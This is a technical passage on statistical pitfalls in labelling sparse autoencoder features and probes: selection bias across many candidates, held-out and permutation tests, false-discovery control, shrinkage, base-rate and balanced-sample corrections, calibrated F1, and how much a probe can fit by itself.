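In *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search*, Tibshirani (2014) measures this flexibility for linear regression in degrees of freedom, defined as the summed covariance between fitted values and outcomes, divided by the noise variance. For a fixed set of inputs, this equals the number of fitted coefficients. Using the data to choose the inputs adds what he calls search degrees of freedom. In one of his examples, with 100 uncorrelated inputs unrelated to the outcome, the method keeps about 32 inputs on average, and the search adds nearly 50 degrees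 of freedom beyond those 32.

He cites a 1998 result by Ye that the degrees of freedom for the single best of many such inputs equal the expected maximum of that many chi-squared variables. For 100,000 inputs this is about 20, compared with 1 for an input chosen in advance.

A similar approximation works for logistic probes if the features are active often enough. On N examples, an unrelated feature lowers the average training loss by about 1/(2N), and the best of 100,000 such features lowers it by about 10/N. With 200 balanced examples, always predicting 0.5 gives a loss of 0.693. The best feature's training loss would be 0.643, but its loss on new examples would be about 0.743, worse than always predicting 0.5. With 10,000 examples, the apparent improvement would be only 0.001.

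A larger autoencoder can also seem to have better features because it has more candidates. With 16 million features, the reduction from luck alone is about 15/N. Comparing the winning features on new examples removes this advantage.

Tuning a threshold for each feature widens the search again. *MAxBench* (2026) binarises each SAE feature at nine different thresholds and keeps its best Matthews correlation coefficient, which is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables. Tuning thresholds also affects P(c|f). In the example of 100,000 features with five firings each, if the researcher can raise any feature's threshold as long as three firings remain, a feature can score 1.00 whenever the concept is present on its three strongest firings. The probability of this for an unrelated feature is 0.1³, so about 100 unrelated features will have a perfect score instead of one.

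### Selecting on one half and estimating on the other

The simplest remedy is to choose the feature, its threshold and its label on one half of the data, then calculate k/n on the other half. Because the second half wasn't used to make the choice, the estimate is unbiased again and the intervals for a single feature apply. This holds however many candidates the researcher searched and however they chose among them. In the example, the feature that scored five out of five would average 0.5 concept tokens in its next five firings.

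As with a probe's training and test sets, the two halves should contain different documents. *ESSI* (2026) holds out 20% of a concept's images and splits by image, so that patches from one image never appear in both sets.

The guarantee also ends once a researcher uses the second half to make a choice. Of the 856 features with at least three matches, about seven will match at least three times in five new firings. A researcher who reports only those seven has selected on luck again. *ESSI* uses its held-out patches to choose how many features to keep, taking the smallest number whose probe reaches 95% of the accuracy of a probe on all features. The chosen set's accuracy on those patches is therefore biased slightly upward, and an unbiased estimate would need a third part of the data.

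Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, used 7,063 prompts to select candidate features and a separate 1,755 for every estimate. However, they were estimating the effects of interventions instead of P(c|f).

Forde and colleagues note that splitting the data between selection and estimation lowers the chance of finding real associations and increases the variance of the estimates. A feature with 8 firings would have about 4 for each, which is too few.

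### Permuted labels

A permutation test uses all the data to ask whether a search would have found an equally good feature by luck.

1. Shuffle the labels among documents of the same length, moving each document's labels as a block, and leave the activations alone.
2. Repeat the whole search, including any tuning of thresholds, and record the best score.
3. Do this 1,000 times.
4. Calculate the share of shuffles in which the best score was at least as high as the one from the real labels.

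If no feature is related to the concept, a 5% cut-off gives a false positive in at most about 5% of searches. Shuffling only the labels also preserves the correlations between features. In the example, 63% of shuffles would contain at least one feature with five out of five, so finding one with the real labels would be no evidence of a relationship. But the test does not correct the estimate for the winning feature.

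*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) replaces the trained network with a random one instead of replacing the labels. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in an MRI scanner. A standard analysis, uncorrected for the number of brain regions tested, found regions that predicted the emotions in the photographs. The paper produces the same artefact by giving BERT, a language model, random weights and running 300 film reviews through it. Many directions in the activations correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05, but none remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

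Shuffling the labels tests whether there is any association between the feature and the concept. Comparing against a random network, which still receives real text with real labels, tests whether training produced that association. A result can pass the first test and fail the second.

### False-discovery control

The strictest common correction, Bonferroni's, divides the allowed error rate by the number of tests. For 100,000 features and a 5% chance of any false discovery, each feature needs a p-value below 0.0000005. If the concept is present in 10% of examples, a feature that fires only on those examples would need to fire at least seven times to reach that level.

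False-discovery control allows some errors but limits their expected share among the reported features. Guo and colleagues applied one such method, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, within each task when selecting candidates. The procedure sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest position i at which the p-value is no greater than q × i/m, and accepts all features up to that position. If the tests are independent, the expected share of errors among the accepted features is at most q.

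Suppose we add 100 real features, each with a true P(c|f) of 0.75 and five firings, to the 100,000 unrelated ones. If we accept every feature with at least three matches, we get about 90 real features and 856 false ones. The procedure with q = 0.1 would typically accept only features that match on all five firings, about 24 real and one false.

The 24 real features would all have an estimate of 1.00, although their true value is 0.75. *The projack* warns about the same problem in genomics, where estimates for significant results remain badly biased unless they account for the selection. False-discovery control also only tests whether P(c|f) differs from the base rate, so a feature with a P(c|f) of 0.12 would pass if it fired often enough.

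Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, uses a different method, knockoffs, which allows for correlated features. It creates a synthetic copy of each feature, with the same correlations but no information about the label beyond what the real features provide. It then fits a penalised logistic regression to predict the label from all the originals and copies. Each feature's score is the size of its own weight minus the size of its copy's weight. A copy gets a larger weight than its original only by chance, so the number of large negative scores indicates how many large positive scores are also due to chance.

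On 4,096 film-review sentences, this method selected 129 of 512 features from the small model Pythia-70M, at a target false-discovery rate of 10%. The other 75% may still carry signal, although Enkhbayar concludes that they do not. A feature that duplicates another may fail the test because the regression gives the weight to the other one. The test also covered only the 512 most active of 32,768 features, which may leave out rare but accurate ones. The false-discovery guarantee requires the correct distribution of the features, but Enkhbayar approximates it with a Gaussian, which fits poorly because SAE features are mostly zero.

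### Intervals that allow for the search

One can also widen the intervals to cover all candidates at once. For a single feature, the exact 95% interval for five out of five has a lower limit of 0.48. Dividing the error rate by 100,000 reduces that limit to 0.05, which is below the 10% base rate. For 600 out of 800, the same correction only widens the Wilson interval from 0.72–0.78 to 0.67–0.82.

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) develops a less strict version for about 10,000 SAE features computed from survey answers and other texts. It limits the probability that k or more intervals miss their true values, where the researcher chooses k. The result holds in large samples, even with many more features than texts. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) constructs an interval for the winner alone. The interval allows any dependence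 between candidates and adapts to the amount of selection bias.

### Shrinkage across features

Shrinkage corrects the estimates by moving each one towards the mean of all the features. In the earlier group of 1,000 features, half of the measured variance was noise, so shrinkage halves each estimate's distance from the mean of 0.50. This lowers the top feature's estimate from 0.729 to 0.615, its expected true value.

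Empirical Bayes methods learn the amount of shrinkage from the data. Forde and colleagues describe one that uses Tweedie's formula,

E(μ|z) = z + d/dz log p(z),

where z is a feature's measured score in standard errors, μ its true score, and p(z) the density of measured scores across all features. Where high scores are rapidly becoming rarer, the slope is negative and the estimate moves down. The formula needs no separate assumption about the distribution of true scores. But it does need a good estimate of p(z), which is hardest to obtain among the few highest scores, where the winner is.

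The mixture of 100 real and 100,000 unrelated features shows how strong the correction can be. If we know the composition of the mixture, Bayes' theorem gives these averages:

| Concept tokens out of five | k/n | Probability that the feature is real | Corrected P(c\|f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

These corrections are right on average across features with the same record, whichever of them the researcher selects. They can be badly wrong for an individual feature. For example, a real feature with three out of five would get 0.12 instead of 0.75. Shrinkage also assumes that the features are exchangeable, meaning that nothing known beforehand sets some apart. Zhao, Lee and Barnes warn that it can mislead when groups truly differ (*On Application of the Empirical Bayes Shrinkage in Epidemiological Settings*, 2010). If features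 from two layers have very different typical values, for instance, each layer should have its own correction.

### Guarantees for the best concept label

Labelling reverses the search by fixing the feature and looking for the concept that best matches it. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) ask how far the winning label can be trusted. They treat labelling as the reverse of machine learning, which searches for a network that matches a human concept.

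Their first result bounds the errors for all concepts at once. For P(c|f) with n independent active examples, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an error larger than r to 2e^(−2nr²). With M concepts, the probability that any estimate is that far off is at most M times as large. Setting this total to δ gives

r = √(ln(2M/δ)/(2n)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate, including the highest, is within r of its true value. For 800 firings and δ = 0.05, r is 0.05 for one concept and 0.07 for 100. If every feature fired 800 times, r would be only 0.11 even for all 10 million feature–concept pairs. With five firings and 100 concepts, r is 0.91, so the estimates are almost uninformative.

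The bound also implies that the winner's true score is at most 2r below the best concept's. It does not guarantee that the winner is a good label, because a very broad concept can have a high P(c|f) without being one.

Yan and colleagues derive similar bounds for other scores, with n replaced by the number of examples that each score depends on. To test the theory, they ran 1,000 simulations, each with 1,000 candidate concepts and a feature active on 5% of examples. As the theory predicts, the gap between the best available score and the true score of the chosen concept shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the size of the dataset.

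Their second result gives a set of candidate labels instead of one:

1. Resample the dataset with replacement, 100 times in their experiments.
2. Run the labelling method on each resample and record the winning concept.
3. Sort the concepts by how often they won.
4. Add concepts to the set, most frequent first, until together they account for at least 95 of the 100 wins.

If the correct concept is missing from the set, it won at most five times, which is unlikely if each run finds it with high probability. The proof assumes that the correct concept is among the candidates and that its true score exceeds every other concept's by at least some gap Δ. A single run then succeeds whenever all errors are below Δ/2.

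The gap largely determines how much data the method needs. With 100 concepts and a gap of 0.20, the bound requires about 415 active examples for a 95% chance of success in one run. With a gap of 0.05, which is plausible for labels as close as "dog" and "pet", it requires about 6,600. A researcher cannot observe the gap directly, because it depends on the true scores.

The proof also wrongly treats the 100 runs as independent. They all resample the same dataset, so a coincidence in that dataset can recur in many runs. If an unrelated feature fires on five examples and all five happen to contain the concept, it will still score 1.00 in 99% of resamples, because every copy of those examples contains the concept too. In addition, p (the error probability of one run) and 1 − p are swapped between the theorem's formula and the last line of its proof. The set is therefore better evidence of stability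 across resamples than of a 95% chance of containing the correct label.

Yan and colleagues applied the procedure to two methods of labelling neurons in three image models. NetDissect compares a neuron's activations with image regions that people have labelled, and CLIP-Dissect uses a model trained on images and text.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetDissect: average share of resamples won by the top label | 79.2% | 91.3% | 27.8% |
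| CLIP-Dissect: average share of resamples won by the top label | 66.9% | 51.2% | 53.7% |
| NetDissect: average number of labels covering 90% of resamples | 2.08 | 1.34 | 6.99 |
| CLIP-Dissect: average number of labels covering 90% of resamples | 3.11 | 5.93 | 5.61 |

In five of the six combinations, labels other than the most frequent one were chosen in at least a fifth of the resamples on average, so a single reported label often leaves out close competitors. Resampling need not add much computation, because the resamples can share the stored activations. For CLIP-Dissect on ConvNeXt-Base, 100 resamples added about 30% to the running time.

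## Rare concepts and artificially balanced data

P(c|f) depends on the concept's base rate. Researchers often change this rate deliberately by training or testing a probe on equal numbers of examples with and without the concept. In the worked example, balancing the data this way raises P(c|f) from 0.75 to 0.997.

### How P(c|f) depends on the base rate

Coverage, C, is 600/1,000 = 0.60. The false-firing rate, a, is the share of tokens without the concept on which the feature fires, which is 200/99,000 = 0.00202. If the base rate is π, a share Cπ of all tokens activate the feature and carry the concept, and a share a(1 − π) activate it without carrying the concept. Bayes' rule then gives

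P(c|f) = Cπ / [Cπ + a(1 − π)].

The same relation is simpler in odds:

P(c|f) / (1 − P(c|f)) = (C/a) × π/(1 − π).

Here C/a is 297, and the odds of the concept before looking at the feature are 1 to 99. Multiplying them gives odds of 3 to 1, which is a probability of 0.75.

If C and a stay fixed, the base rate has these effects:

| Base rate | P(c\|f) | Lift | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.997 | 2.0 | 0.75 |
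| 10% | 0.97 | 9.7 | 0.74 |
| 1% | 0.75 | 75 | 0.67 |
| 0.1% | 0.23 | 229 | 0.33 |
| 0.01% | 0.03 | 288 | 0.06 |

The same feature is almost always right in the first row but wrong on 97% of its firings in the last row. Lift instead rises toward 297 as the concept gets rarer. If a concept appears on one token in 10,000, a feature with the same coverage would need a false-firing rate of about one in 50,000 to reach a P(c|f) of 0.75.

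Deleting data has the same effect. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (Siblini, Fréry and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this by removing a random half of the positive examples. If we remove 500 of the 1,000 concept tokens this way, the feature still fires on 60% of the remaining concept tokens and 0.2% of the other tokens, but P(c|f) falls to 300/(300 + 200) = 0.60.

### Balanced samples and class weights

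Suppose a researcher keeps all 1,000 concept tokens and randomly samples 1,000 of the 99,000 others. Each other token has a 1 in 99 chance of being selected, so the sample includes about two of the 200 on which the feature is active.

| | Concept present | Concept absent |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 600 | 2 |
| Feature inactive | 400 | 998 |

Counting now gives 600/602 = 0.997. An unpenalised probe with an on/off input gives the same answer, because it reproduces the counted proportion in any sample it is fitted to. Its weight is still about 6.61, but its intercept rises from −5.51 to −0.91. SPARC's tasks are balanced in this way, with as many negative images as positive ones.

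Class weights have the same effect without removing any examples. They multiply each example's loss by a number that depends on its class. The "balanced" setting in scikit-learn chooses these numbers so that both classes have the same total weight, which here means 50 for each concept token and 0.505 for each other token. On active tokens, the condition for the minimum of the loss becomes

50 × 600 × (1 − p₁) = 0.505 × 200 × p₁,

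which gives p₁ = 30,000/30,101 = 0.997. This estimate is less noisy than the one from the balanced sample because it uses all 200 active negatives. But it still describes a corpus in which half the tokens carry the concept.

### Converting back to the natural rate

Suppose the sample keeps a share r₁ of the positives and a share r₀ of the negatives. Active positives and active negatives shrink by the same two shares on average, so the odds in the sample are r₁/r₀ times the natural odds. To undo this, we multiply by the ratio of the natural class odds to the sampled class odds:

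natural odds = sampled odds × [π/(1 − π)] / [s/(1 − s)],

where s is the share of positives in the sample. In the balanced sample s is 0.5, so the ratio is 1/99. The expected odds on active tokens are 297, and 297/99 = 3, which gives 0.75 again. If exactly two active negatives remain, the result is 0.752.

For a probe, multiplying the odds means shifting the intercept by the logarithm of the ratio:

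b(natural) = b(sampled) − ln{[(1 − π)/π] × [s/(1 − s)]} = −0.91 − ln 99 = −5.51.

The weight doesn't change. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, call this prior correction. With balanced class weights, the same shift applies if s is the weighted share of positives, which is again 0.5.

At a base rate of 1%, a balanced probe's output of 0.5 converts to a probability of 0.01, 0.9 to 0.08, 0.99 to 0.50 and 0.999 to 0.91. Small rounding errors matter near the top of the scale. For example, an output that converts to 0.75 gives 0.77 if it is first rounded to 0.997.

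King and Zeng warn that the correction works only if the sample includes either all the examples in each class or a random selection of them. Their example is a study that compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random sample of people without the disease. The two groups also differ in how readily they seek medical care, and shifting the intercept can't remove that difference. The same problem arises if a researcher takes concept examples from one corpus and negatives from another, or picks negatives because they resemble the concept.

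For graded activations, the correction also assumes that the logistic curve has the right shape. In the earlier example, where the four quarters of the active tokens have strengths of 1 to 4, counting labels gives 0.75. An unpenalised probe fitted to the full corpus gives an average probability of 0.69 on active tokens, while one fitted to a balanced sample with the expected proportions, and then shifted by ln 99, gives 0.79. The probes differ because each sample leads to a different compromise between fitting the inactive tokens and fitting the four quarters.

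As an alternative, King and Zeng weight the sampled examples back to their natural proportions before fitting. Here, each negative gets 99 times the weight of a positive, which on average reproduces the full-corpus fit, 0.69. They recommend weighting unless the researcher is confident of the model's form. The usual standard errors from software are badly biased with this method, so they use a robust version.

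### What balancing costs and saves

Correcting the base rate does not restore the discarded negatives. Each active negative in the balanced sample now represents 99 in the corpus, so the corrected estimate depends heavily on how many of them happen to be drawn:

| Active negatives in the sample | Probability | Corrected P(c\|f) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
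| 3 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| 4 or more | 0.15 | 0.60 or less |

Over many such samples, the estimate would average 0.77 with a standard deviation of 0.13. That is about as uncertain as a count from 11 firings, even though the sample contains around 602 active tokens. A Wilson interval for the false-firing rate, based on two active tokens out of 1,000, puts P(c|f) between 0.45 and 0.92, compared with 0.72 to 0.78 from the full corpus.

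This noise also affects comparisons between features. Suppose a second feature fires on 600 concept tokens and 67 others, so its P(c|f) is 0.90. In separate balanced samples, the first feature, though worse, would tie with or beat the second nearly a third of the time.

Still, balancing can save a lot of work. King and Zeng studied wars between pairs of countries, using 303,814 observations, of which only 1,042 were wars. They show that collecting all the wars and a small sample of the peaceful cases could save up to 99% of the variable costs of data collection, with little loss of accuracy in the coefficients. They suggest starting with equal numbers and adding negatives until the confidence intervals are narrow enough, which rarely takes more than two to five times as many negatives as positives.

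This advice suits a researcher who wants a probe's weight, a concept's direction in activation space or a ranking of examples, because the shift in the intercept doesn't affect any of these. But Tyagi and Heimersheim found that discarding negatives can make a probe rank examples less well when there are only a few positives.

Even with five times as many negatives, the estimate of P(c|f) has a standard deviation of about 0.06. The quickest way to estimate P(c|f) is to label a random sample of active tokens, because 285 tokens are enough for a margin of error of 0.05. Balancing by concept saves labels only if the researcher can find the positives without labelling everything, for example with a character rule or a database.

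### What King and Zeng's bias correction does

King and Zeng also found that ordinary logistic regression underestimates the probability of rare events in finite samples. This is a separate problem from balanced sampling. For a probe whose weight is known to be 1, they derive an approximate bias in the intercept of

(π − 0.5) / [Nπ(1 − π)],

where N is the number of examples. When π is small, this is close to −1 divided by twice the number of positives. With 1,000 positives among 100,000 tokens, the bias is −0.0005, which is negligible. With 10 positives among 1,000 tokens it is −0.05, so the odds are about 5% too low.

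The number of positives therefore matters more than their share. Allison (2012), in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events*, says that 20 events in a sample of 1,000 are a problem while 2,000 in 100,000 are plenty, though the base rate is 2% in both. Very rare events can cause problems even in large samples. In King and Zeng's simulations with 20,000 observations and about 30 events, their method and ordinary logistic regression differed by up to 1.8 percentage points on average.

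The small-sample bias of an on/off probe is in its log odds, not in k/n, so none of this means that the 0.75 in the worked example is too low. A graded probe, however, can underestimate probabilities in the way King and Zeng describe, because it uses the same intercept and weight for every activation strength.

King and Zeng add a second correction for uncertainty in the coefficients, which moves each probability towards 0.5. This raises the probability of most rare events, but it would lower a P(c|f) of 0.75. Taken alone, it would lower that estimate by about 0.03 if it came from 6 of 8 firings and by only 0.0003 if it came from 600 of 800. The correction is a form of shrinkage, and King and Zeng acknowledge that it adds bias but reduces the typical error.

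The lecture notes *Analyzing Rare Events with Logistic Regression* report that King and Zeng's method overcorrects somewhat in samples below about 200, and recommend penalised likelihood, such as Firth's correction. In King and Zeng's experiments, Firth's method and theirs gave almost identical answers.

The documentation of Zelig, a software package that implements King and Zeng's methods, lists the two kinds of correction as separate options. If the user doesn't supply the population share of positives, the software corrects only the finite-sample bias. A researcher who ran it on the balanced sample without that share would still get a probability close to 0.997.

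### Which scores can tell a good label from a broad one

A low base rate also makes it harder to judge whether a label fits a feature. In the worked example, the feature agrees with the label on 99.4% of tokens, but a feature that never fired would agree on 99.0%.

Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 scores in a framework they call NeuronEval. Each score is a function of two lists, which contain the feature's value and the concept label for every example. They illustrate the problem with the pets neuron mentioned earlier, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

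| Label | P(c\|f) | Coverage | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Animal | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

"Animal" ties with "pet" on P(c|f), and "dog" and "cat" tie with it on coverage. Only IoU puts "pet" alone at the top.

This example is the basis of their two tests with altered labels. The missing-labels test deletes about half of the labels to imitate a label that is too narrow. The extra-labels test doubles the number of labels to imitate one that is too broad. The score should fall in both tests, and it passes a test if it falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons.

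The table gives the results for real neurons and probes. Oikarinen and colleagues also ran both tests on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly. The last column comes from their ranking experiment on neurons with known concepts. Most of these neurons are in the final layer, where each neuron corresponds to one of the model's output classes.

| Score | Fell when labels were missing | Fell when labels were added | Ranking of known labels |
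|---|---|---|---|
| P(c\|f) | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Coverage | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | 0.72 |
| ROC-AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | 0.77 |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | 0.87 |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sampling | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |

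Only five scores passed both tests on real and simulated neurons: correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, F1 and IoU. Two others had mixed results.

P(c|f) scores 0% on the extra-labels test because extra labels can never lower it. Its denominator is the number of active examples, which doesn't depend on the labels. An extra label on an active example raises the numerator, and one on an inactive example changes nothing. P(c|f) also scored 0% when a real broader category, such as the parent of an image class in the WordNet dictionary, replaced the random extra labels.

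Coverage has the opposite weakness. Randomly deleting labels removes about the same share from active and inactive examples, so the ratio stays the same on average. It falls only by chance, in roughly half of cases.

Most of the other failures come from rarity. Doubling the labels lowers accuracy by 0.10 for a simulated neuron that is active on 10% of examples, but by only 0.0001 for one active on 0.01%, because almost all examples are still correct negatives. F1 drops by about 0.33 at every frequency. This matters for SAE features, most of which fire rarely.

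A score can pass the tests and still be unreliable. Adding 1 to every activation in one image model cut the ranking result for cosine similarity to below 0.05 but left the other scores unchanged. Oikarinen and colleagues caution that final-layer neurons may differ from those in hidden layers. The failure of P(c|f) matters when choosing a label, but not when judging how reliable a monitor's alarm is.

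### Sampling the informative examples

The last row of the NeuronEval table shows another artificially balanced sample. Top-and-random sampling takes half of the examples from the strongest activations and half at random from the whole dataset, so fewer examples need labels when the concept is rare. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 of each. On this sample, correlation no longer passes the extra-labels test, and its ranking result drops from 0.88 to 0.66. If a concept is present in one example in 1,000, doubling its labels will rarely change any of the 25 random examples, and the strongest activations mostly have the label already, so the score behaves more like P(c|f).

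The remedy is to weight each sampled example by p/q, where p is its probability under uniform sampling and q is its actual probability of selection. Giving each negative in the balanced sample a weight of 99 follows the same principle. Members of the same group applied it to image models in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025). Paying three people to label every image for one neuron-explanation pair would cost about $600. The researchers instead sampled images with probabilities based on the neuron's activation and an automatic guess at the label from SigLIP, a model that matches images with text. A small constant gave every image some chance of selection. The weighted sample estimated the correlation about as accurately as a uniform sample with 30 times as many labels.

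Human raters in that study gave the wrong label 13% of the time. At this error rate, raters labelling the worked example would mark 870 of the 1,000 concept tokens but also wrongly mark 12,870 others, so only about 6% of the marked tokens would carry the concept.

To allow for this, the researchers applied Bayes' rule to the ratings. If the prior probability that the concept is present is 1% and rating errors are independent, one "yes" raises that probability to 6%, and three "yes" ratings out of three raise it to 75%. A majority vote would treat the concept as certainly present after those three ratings. Using Bayes' rule to combine ratings reduced the number needed for a given accuracy by a further factor of about five.

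### Calibrated F1

F1 passes both NeuronEval tests, but it depends on the base rate, as the first table in this section shows. This makes scores hard to compare across concepts, or across periods in which a concept becomes more or less common. Siblini and colleagues encountered this problem in fraud detection. If a detector's score and the share of fraudulent payments fall together, we cannot tell from the score alone whether the detector has got worse.

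Their solution is to calculate the score as if the base rate were a chosen reference rate, π₀. This requires multiplying the false positives by

κ = π(1 − π₀) / [π₀(1 − π)].

With the feature as the predictor, the worked example has 600 true positives (TP), 200 false positives (FP) and 400 false negatives (FN). The calibrated scores are

calibrated P(c|f) = TP / (TP + κ·FP)

calibrated F1 = 2TP / (2TP + κ·FP + FN).

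"Calibrated" here means adjusted to a reference rate, not that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. With π₀ = 0.5, κ is 1/99, so the calibrated P(c|f) is 0.997 and the calibrated F1 is 0.75. With π₀ = 0.001, κ is 10.1 and the scores are 0.23 and 0.33. These match the corresponding rows of the first table because calibration is the odds correction with a different target rate.

Siblini and colleagues' formula gave results very close to the average from repeated random undersampling on a set of credit card payments, of which 0.17% were fraudulent. The formula also avoids the noise of a single balanced sample because it reweights the false positives instead of discarding any.

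The reference rate can change which feature wins. Suppose a second feature fires on 900 of the 1,000 concept tokens but also on 2,000 others:

| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| P(c\|f) at the natural rate of 1% | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| F1 at the natural rate of 1% | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Calibrated F1, π₀ = 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Calibrated F1, π₀ = 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.08 |

A reference rate of 0.5 favours the second feature because false positives carry little weight at that rate. At the natural rate, more than two-thirds of that feature's firings are false positives.

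Siblini and colleagues found such disagreements when they ranked 30 models on each of several hundred datasets. On the four datasets with fewer than 1% positives, scores calibrated to a reference rate of 0.5 agreed more with ROC-AUC than with the original scores. They advise choosing a reference rate close to the natural one if the aim is to preserve what the original score measures.

### Labelling features for steering

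In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) use calibrated F1 to label SAE features from the model Gemma 2 with the tags that users give posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums.

1. For each post, calculate the share of tokens on which the feature is active.
2. Treat the feature as predicting the tag if this share exceeds a threshold, and try thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95.
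3. Calculate calibrated F1 at each threshold, with π₀ = 0.001, and keep the highest value.
4. Discard tags that appear on fewer than 50 posts.
5. Discard features with little effect on the model's output, using the score developed by Arad and colleagues.
6. Keep the 50 best pairs of feature and tag.

If a feature is active on 36 of a post's 200 tokens, its share is 0.18, so it predicts the tag at thresholds of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 but not at the higher ones. Using the share largely avoids the bias towards long texts that arises when one active token makes the whole post count as active.

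A reference rate of 0.5 worked poorly. Jørgensen and Hansen suggest this is because people tag a post's main topic and leave out topics it mentions only briefly. A feature for Europe may then fire correctly on a post about doctoral applications that has no "Europe" tag. With a low reference rate, false positives count for more, so the best threshold is higher and selects posts in which the topic comes up often. The best threshold was also high in simulations with two overlapping normal distributions. The rate itself was tuned by hand on seven of the eleven forums and one of the two layers.

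The selected features steered the model much better than an earlier benchmark had found for SAE features. On several forums they came close to LoRA, a fine-tuning method, although simply asking the model to include the topic still worked better. Leaving out the score from step 5 made only a modest difference, so features selected only for their association with tags still had useful effects on the output.

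It is less clear how much of the improvement came from calibration. Ordinary F1 had done poorly in early trials but seemed to work well in a later run. Jørgensen and Hansen think this was probably because they had raised the minimum number of posts per tag from 20 to 50. Calibration removes the dependence on the base rate but does not make a small sample more informative. In their simulations, the calibrated score varied widely when there were few positive examples. The method also did not steer a Llama model well.

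Using the same reference rate for every tag makes their scores easier to compare, because a common tag no longer gets a higher F1 merely for being common. But calibrated F1 doesn't show how often the feature is right when it fires on the actual data. A feature with a coverage of 0.60 and a false-firing rate of 0.00202 has the same calibrated F1 whether the concept occurs in 10% of examples or 0.01%. Its P(c|f) is 0.97 in the first case and 0.03 in the second. That difference may not matter for steering, where the researcher turns the feature up deliberately, but in the second case a monitor would raise about 34 false alarms for every correct one.

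## How much the probe can learn by itself

A logistic regression can take one feature, several features, or the whole activation vector as input. It can miss a concept that the network represents well if it has too few inputs, and it can fit labels that are unrelated to the activations if it has too many. The range of patterns that a probe can fit is called its capacity.

### From one feature to the whole activation vector

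The parameter counts below are for an activation vector of 2,304 numbers, the size used in the small model Gemma 2 2B.

| Probe | Inputs | Parameters | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-feature | 1 feature | 2 | Probability of the concept given that feature's strength |
| k-sparse, with k = 16 | 16 features | 17 | Probability given the strengths of those 16 features |
| Dense | 2,304 activations | 2,305 | Probability given the whole vector, if the log odds are linear |
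| Nonlinear, with one layer of 1,000 hidden units | 2,304 activations | About 2.3 million | Probability given the whole vector, without assuming linear log odds |

P(c|f) and a dense probe's output are different probabilities, even for the same token. In the worked example, P(c|f) is 0.75 for the 800 active tokens as a group. A dense probe might give 600 of them a probability of 0.98 and the other 200 a probability of 0.06. The average is still (588 + 12)/800 = 0.75, but the dense probe can give different tokens different probabilities because it also uses the rest of the vector.

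A dense probe's success is no evidence about any one feature. An SAE computes its features from the activation vector, so the vector contains at least as much information about the concept as any feature does. A dense probe could detect the concept perfectly whether a given feature had a P(c|f) of 0.75 or 0.01.

A k-sparse probe has a milder version of this problem, because the weight of each feature depends on which other features the probe uses. A nonlinear probe can also fit patterns that no weighted sum can, such as a concept that is present when exactly one of two features is active.

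### More weights than examples

Suppose we train a dense probe on 2,000 tokens. For each token i, we want the log odds to equal a target tᵢ, say +5 if the concept is present and −5 if it is absent:

w·xᵢ + b = tᵢ.

This gives 2,000 linear equations with 2,305 unknowns. If the points are in general position, meaning here that no equation's left-hand side is a combination of the others, the equations have a solution for every choice of targets. The probe then gives a probability of 0.993 to every token labelled with the concept and 0.007 to every other token, even if we chose the labels by tossing a coin. The two classes are again completely separated, so an unpenalised probe has no finite best weights.

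A dense probe can fit most labellings of even larger samples. Cover's theorem, from 1965, gives the share of possible labellings that a linear probe can separate. For this probe, the share is almost 100% with 4,200 tokens, exactly half with 4,610 and almost zero with 5,000. A single feature with a different value on each of 100 tokens can separate only 2 of the roughly 10²⁹ ways of labelling half of them as the concept.

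Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained unpenalised logistic probes to detect 148 kinds of object, such as cars and dogs, from the activations of the image model ResNet-50. Each probe had 50 training images with the object and 50 without. For all 148 objects, the two sets of training images could be separated perfectly. We would expect this even with random labels, because there were far more activations than images, so the perfect separation is no evidence that the network represents the objects. On new images, the probes averaged 81% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

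When many directions separate the training images, which one the probe learns depends on the training method. Stochastic gradient descent tends towards the direction with the widest gap between the classes, while Adam, another common optimiser, reaches a clearly different one. A ridge penalty would keep the weights finite. Firth's correction would not help, because its log-determinant is minus infinity when there are more weights than examples.

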